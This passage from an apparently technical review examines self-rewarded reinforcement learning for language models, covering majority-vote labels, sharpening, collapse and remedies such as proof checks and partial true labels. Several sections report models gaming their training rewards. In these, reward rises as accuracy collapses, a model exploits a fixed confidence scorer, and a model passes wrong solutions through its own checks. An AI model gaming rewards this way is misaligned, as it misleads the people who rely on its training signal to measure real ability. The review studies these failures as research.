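
Once all ten answers share the error, their rewards are all wrong and all equal. GRPO relies on differences between rewards, so the model cannot learn to correct the error.

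Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy of labels and rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers. If 63% of labels are wrong and 16.6% of answers match them, about 10% of rewards will be wrong, close to the 8% they found.

The 92% is less impressive given that the model was right only about 13% of the time. A critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. J is negative on a question with a wrong label, as with any wrong answer key. In the example, it is −3/8, or about −0.38, because three of the eight wrong answers match the label. When the wrong answers are scattered, fewer match the label and J stays close to zero. Early in training, the model therefore gets a strong, accurate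 signal on questions with right labels and a weak, misleading one on questions with wrong labels.

### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards of this kind can only strengthen what the model already prefers. They start from the usual training objective, which is to increase the reward while staying close to the current model. The best solution multiplies the current model's probability of each response by exp(reward ÷ β), where β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the current model, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

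With a majority-vote reward, this factor is e^(1/β) for every response that gives the majority answer and 1 for every other response. The majority answer's share of all responses becomes:

new share = share × e^(1/β) ÷ (share × e^(1/β) + 1 − share)

The new share is always larger than the old one. Real training takes only one step towards this solution before the next vote, so the share still rises, but by less. If the same answer keeps winning, its share approaches 100%. Here is the calculation for the ten-answer example with β set to 1, assuming that each update reaches the best solution.

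| Updates | Answer that starts at 30% | Answer that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 54% | 13% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 3% |
| 4 | 96% | 1% |

This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Four updates turn the model's weak preference for the first answer into near certainty and almost eliminate the second, even if the second is correct. He and colleagues extend the argument to confidence rewards, which also strengthen whatever the model already considers likely. Such training helps only on questions where the model already prefers the correct answer.

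The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, which is not always true early in training, when two answers may be nearly tied. He and colleagues tested how often a preference is reversed in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it started with, whether right or wrong.

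The argument also treats each question separately, although training on one changes the answers to others. When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where the reward mostly favoured a wrong solution, it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues next trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With majority-vote rewards, its accuracy on three competition tests at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the true answers. Its accuracy then fell, while the reward it gave itself kept rising. They tried five kinds of reward and tuned the settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

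Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case from another study, in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

The rewards failed in different ways, depending on their formulas. A two-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.81, while a ten-token response at 0.95 per token has only 0.60. Rewarding the total therefore favours short responses, and the model trained this way became abrupt. Averaging over tokens favours the longer response here, because each of its tokens is more probable. The models trained on averages raised them by repeating predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

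Using a fixed copy of the original model to measure confidence keeps the standard from drifting, but the model in training can learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this happened after about 100 steps with a fixed self-certainty scorer, while a scorer that changed with the model lasted for all 150 steps of the run. In longer runs elsewhere, scorers that changed with the model also collapsed.

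Some models collapse much sooner than others. A base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, whereas a Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as an inexpensive test of which models are worth training. They say the test needs no known answers, but they define collapse by the accuracy of the rewards, which can't be measured without known answers.

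#### The exception for small sets

The number of training problems mattered more than most settings. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Repetition can't explain the collapse, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

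Training on the 40 problems of a competition test was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both that test and another. This fits the encouraging results of Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small test sets.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on two other tests still improved. Correct labels can't explain that improvement. The model may have learned to finish its responses in the right format, or strengthened habits that work on other problems, as some models do under random rewards. On the 32 problems, training made the model more certain of wrong answers, so training can be "stable" even when the labels do harm.

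### Why more problems can cause a collapse

Adding questions makes training less stable, and some collapsed models give the same answer to everything. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both effects by the parameters that questions share. For example, a model's bias towards a particular number affects its answers to many questions at once. Sharpening the answers to each question separately doesn't explain either effect.

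Ding's simplest model has N questions with two possible answers each. The strength of the model's preference on one question changes as follows:

change = (η ÷ N) × push from this question + η × λ² × average push from all questions

Here η is the step size, a push is the average effect of one question's vote, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. The first term is ordinary sharpening. Unlike the second term, it slows down as N grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training.

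If the model prefers each answer on half the questions, their pushes cancel out and the second term is zero. But votes are random, so one answer will sometimes get slightly ahead. With three votes per question, a small shift towards one answer grows while the model gives its preferred answers a probability below about 79%, and fades above that level. The outcome of training therefore depends on whether the questions settle before the shared shift grows large enough to reverse them. Having more questions makes them take longer to settle, which gives the shift more time to grow.

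In Ding's simulations, the shift usually won once the number of questions passed a threshold:

critical number of questions ≈ 2.6 ÷ (λ² × G)

G measures how much the shift can grow before the questions settle, and it is smaller for a more confident model. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 500 questions for a model that starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers, and about 4,500 for one that starts at 73%. Above 79% confidence there is no threshold, because the shift never grows. Doubling λ divides the threshold by about four. In one set of simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of questions, but when the number of questions was above the threshold, accuracy still fell to chance because every question ended with the same answer.

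The best evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse comes from a small neural network that had to decide which half of six digits had the larger sum. Ding changed the network so that it also processed the digits with their halves swapped and subtracted that result from the original one, which cancels any bias that affects both equally. This version never collapsed. It did collapse when Ding added a shared bias back, and nearly every run failed when the bias was strong enough.

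Ding's theory is less good at predicting which networks will collapse. Forecasts based on the untrained network's properties ranked runs well by risk, but they were right no more often than predicting collapse every time would have been. In one setting where, according to the theory, a shared shift had essentially no room to grow, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern unrelated to the task took over. Varied answers therefore don't prove that training is working. These experiments used a small network with two possible answers, and no one has yet shown that the same mechanism explains the collapse of large language models.

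### Losses that an average hides

Average accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse at many questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on 45, falls from 60% to 20% on another 20, and stays the same on the rest. Its average accuracy rises by one point, even though it now answers a fifth of the questions correctly much less often.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Across two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of problems throughout training. They got worse at another 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their average accuracy nevertheless held steady or rose.

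These categories exaggerate the contrast. A problem counted as deteriorated if the model's accuracy on it started at 50% or higher and later fell by more than 20 points, so the model might still solve it some of the time. A problem counted as learned only if accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%, so an improvement from 20% to 90% did not count. The losses were also concentrated in one model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems deteriorated for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, so the Llama model accounts for roughly four fifths of the total.

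Lin and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They also report that 90% of the problems in the set deteriorated or were never solved, and that late in training the right answer almost never won the vote on these problems. Both can hardly be true at the same point in training, so the accuracy figure may come from an earlier point. Tracking individual problems is still worthwhile, but the size of the hidden loss in this model is uncertain.

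Lin and colleagues found that how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next can serve as a warning sign, even when the correct answer isn't known. 41.1% of the Llama model's samples were correct while its majority answers were still changing, but only 3.3% were correct once the changes stopped. Their remedy weakens the reward while the vote is unstable, gives some credit to common minority answers, and often skips problems that were once contested but now look settled. With this remedy, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 53.8% to 24.0%.

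Such methods can't determine which answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority label into two parts. A small sample may not show the model's most likely answer, and that answer may itself be wrong, which generally can't be detected without outside evidence. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, but a mistake the model makes consistently will still be rewarded.

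### How much outside evidence is enough?

#### Proving the majority answer

In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer. Another system translates the question and the candidate answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tries to prove the answer correct. If it succeeds, responses with that answer earn the reward. This check takes a lot of computation, but only one answer per question needs it.

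If the proof attempt fails, the method stops favouring the majority answer and rewards the others according to how common they are. In the ten-answer example, the two correct answers would get the highest reward because they are the only remaining answers that agree with each other. If two of the remaining wrong answers had also matched, they would have received the same reward.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. These are average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions:

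| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Vote and proof check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The proof check did about as well as the true answers, even though about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong and it failed to prove 12% of the correct ones. It accepted wrong answers mainly because the translation into Lean can change the question.

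The proof check's advantage over plain voting is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. By their formula, this is identical to a plain vote, since the majority answer earns the reward either way. Yet it scored 4.4 points lower than the vote for Qwen3-1.7B and 7.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that rewarding an unproved majority does harm, but identical rewards can produce different results only through chance or implementation. Those gaps are larger than the 0.9 to 2.8 points by which the proof check beat the vote. The training curves are somewhat better evidence for the proof check, since accuracy rose steadily with it and collapsed with two confidence rewards.

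#### Buying a few known answers

Where proofs are impractical, people can supply some of the answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that wrong labels cause the collapse. Training became stable when they removed the questions whose majority label was wrong.

They then asked which labels are most worth correcting. For each question, they calculated the advantages that GRPO would assign with the true answer and with the majority label, and measured the distance between the two sets:

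gap = √(sum of squared differences between the two advantages of each response)

Knowing the correct answer helps more when the model already produces it occasionally. In the ten-answer example, the gap is about 5.2, but it would be only 3.2 if none of the ten answers were correct, because the model would then have no correct answer to reinforce.

Correcting the labels with the largest gaps prevented collapse, while correcting the same number of labels at random did not. Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so this comparison shows what an ideal choice of labels would achieve. The practical method uses small classifiers to predict the gap from the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. It keeps the majority labels that look reliable, obtains true answers for the doubtful questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the other doubtful questions.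 With true answers for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat training on majority votes alone and came much closer to the results of training with every answer known.

#### A weak tool as an extra vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers before the majority vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed this check were right. Giving those answers more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse.

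An unreliable check can settle a close vote without overturning a clear one if it is used to weight answers, but the same check can produce a wrong label if it is used to discard them. Suppose, hypothetically, that an accepted answer counts as three votes and a rejected answer as one. In the ten-answer example, the tool accepts both correct answers, one copy of the shared error and three stray errors, so only a third of what it accepts is right. The correct answer now beats the shared error by six votes to five. On an easier question, the model gives the right answer six times, but the tool rejects all six and accepts only a single stray error. Discarding rejected answers would make that error the label, whereas with weighting the right answer still wins by six votes to three.

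### When checking is easier than solving

Without outside evidence, a model may also do better if it checks its answers instead of counting how often it gives each one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 means finding 3 × 7 + 5 among many possible expressions, but checking it takes two steps of arithmetic.

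In one experiment, two small Qwen3 base models trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote solutions, then judged whether each reached the target, and its verdict set the reward. This reward led to higher accuracy than one based on confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, when the model began to find wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered. True performance kept rising, so the self-assigned reward had not diverged from the real one as it did in the runs that collapsed.

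The method depends on the model being able to carry out the check. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He et al. group this method with external rewards such as running code, because a check of arithmetic has a definite answer that does not depend on the model's confidence. But the model still does the checking, so this is self-critique and can inherit the model's mistakes. The verdicts' accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, and the experiment does not show whether they would stay that accurate in much longer training. Countdown is also unusually well suited to self-critique, since each verdict takes only a few sums. DeepSeek needed expert scores to train its critic of written proofs, where checking can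 be nearly as hard as solving the problem.
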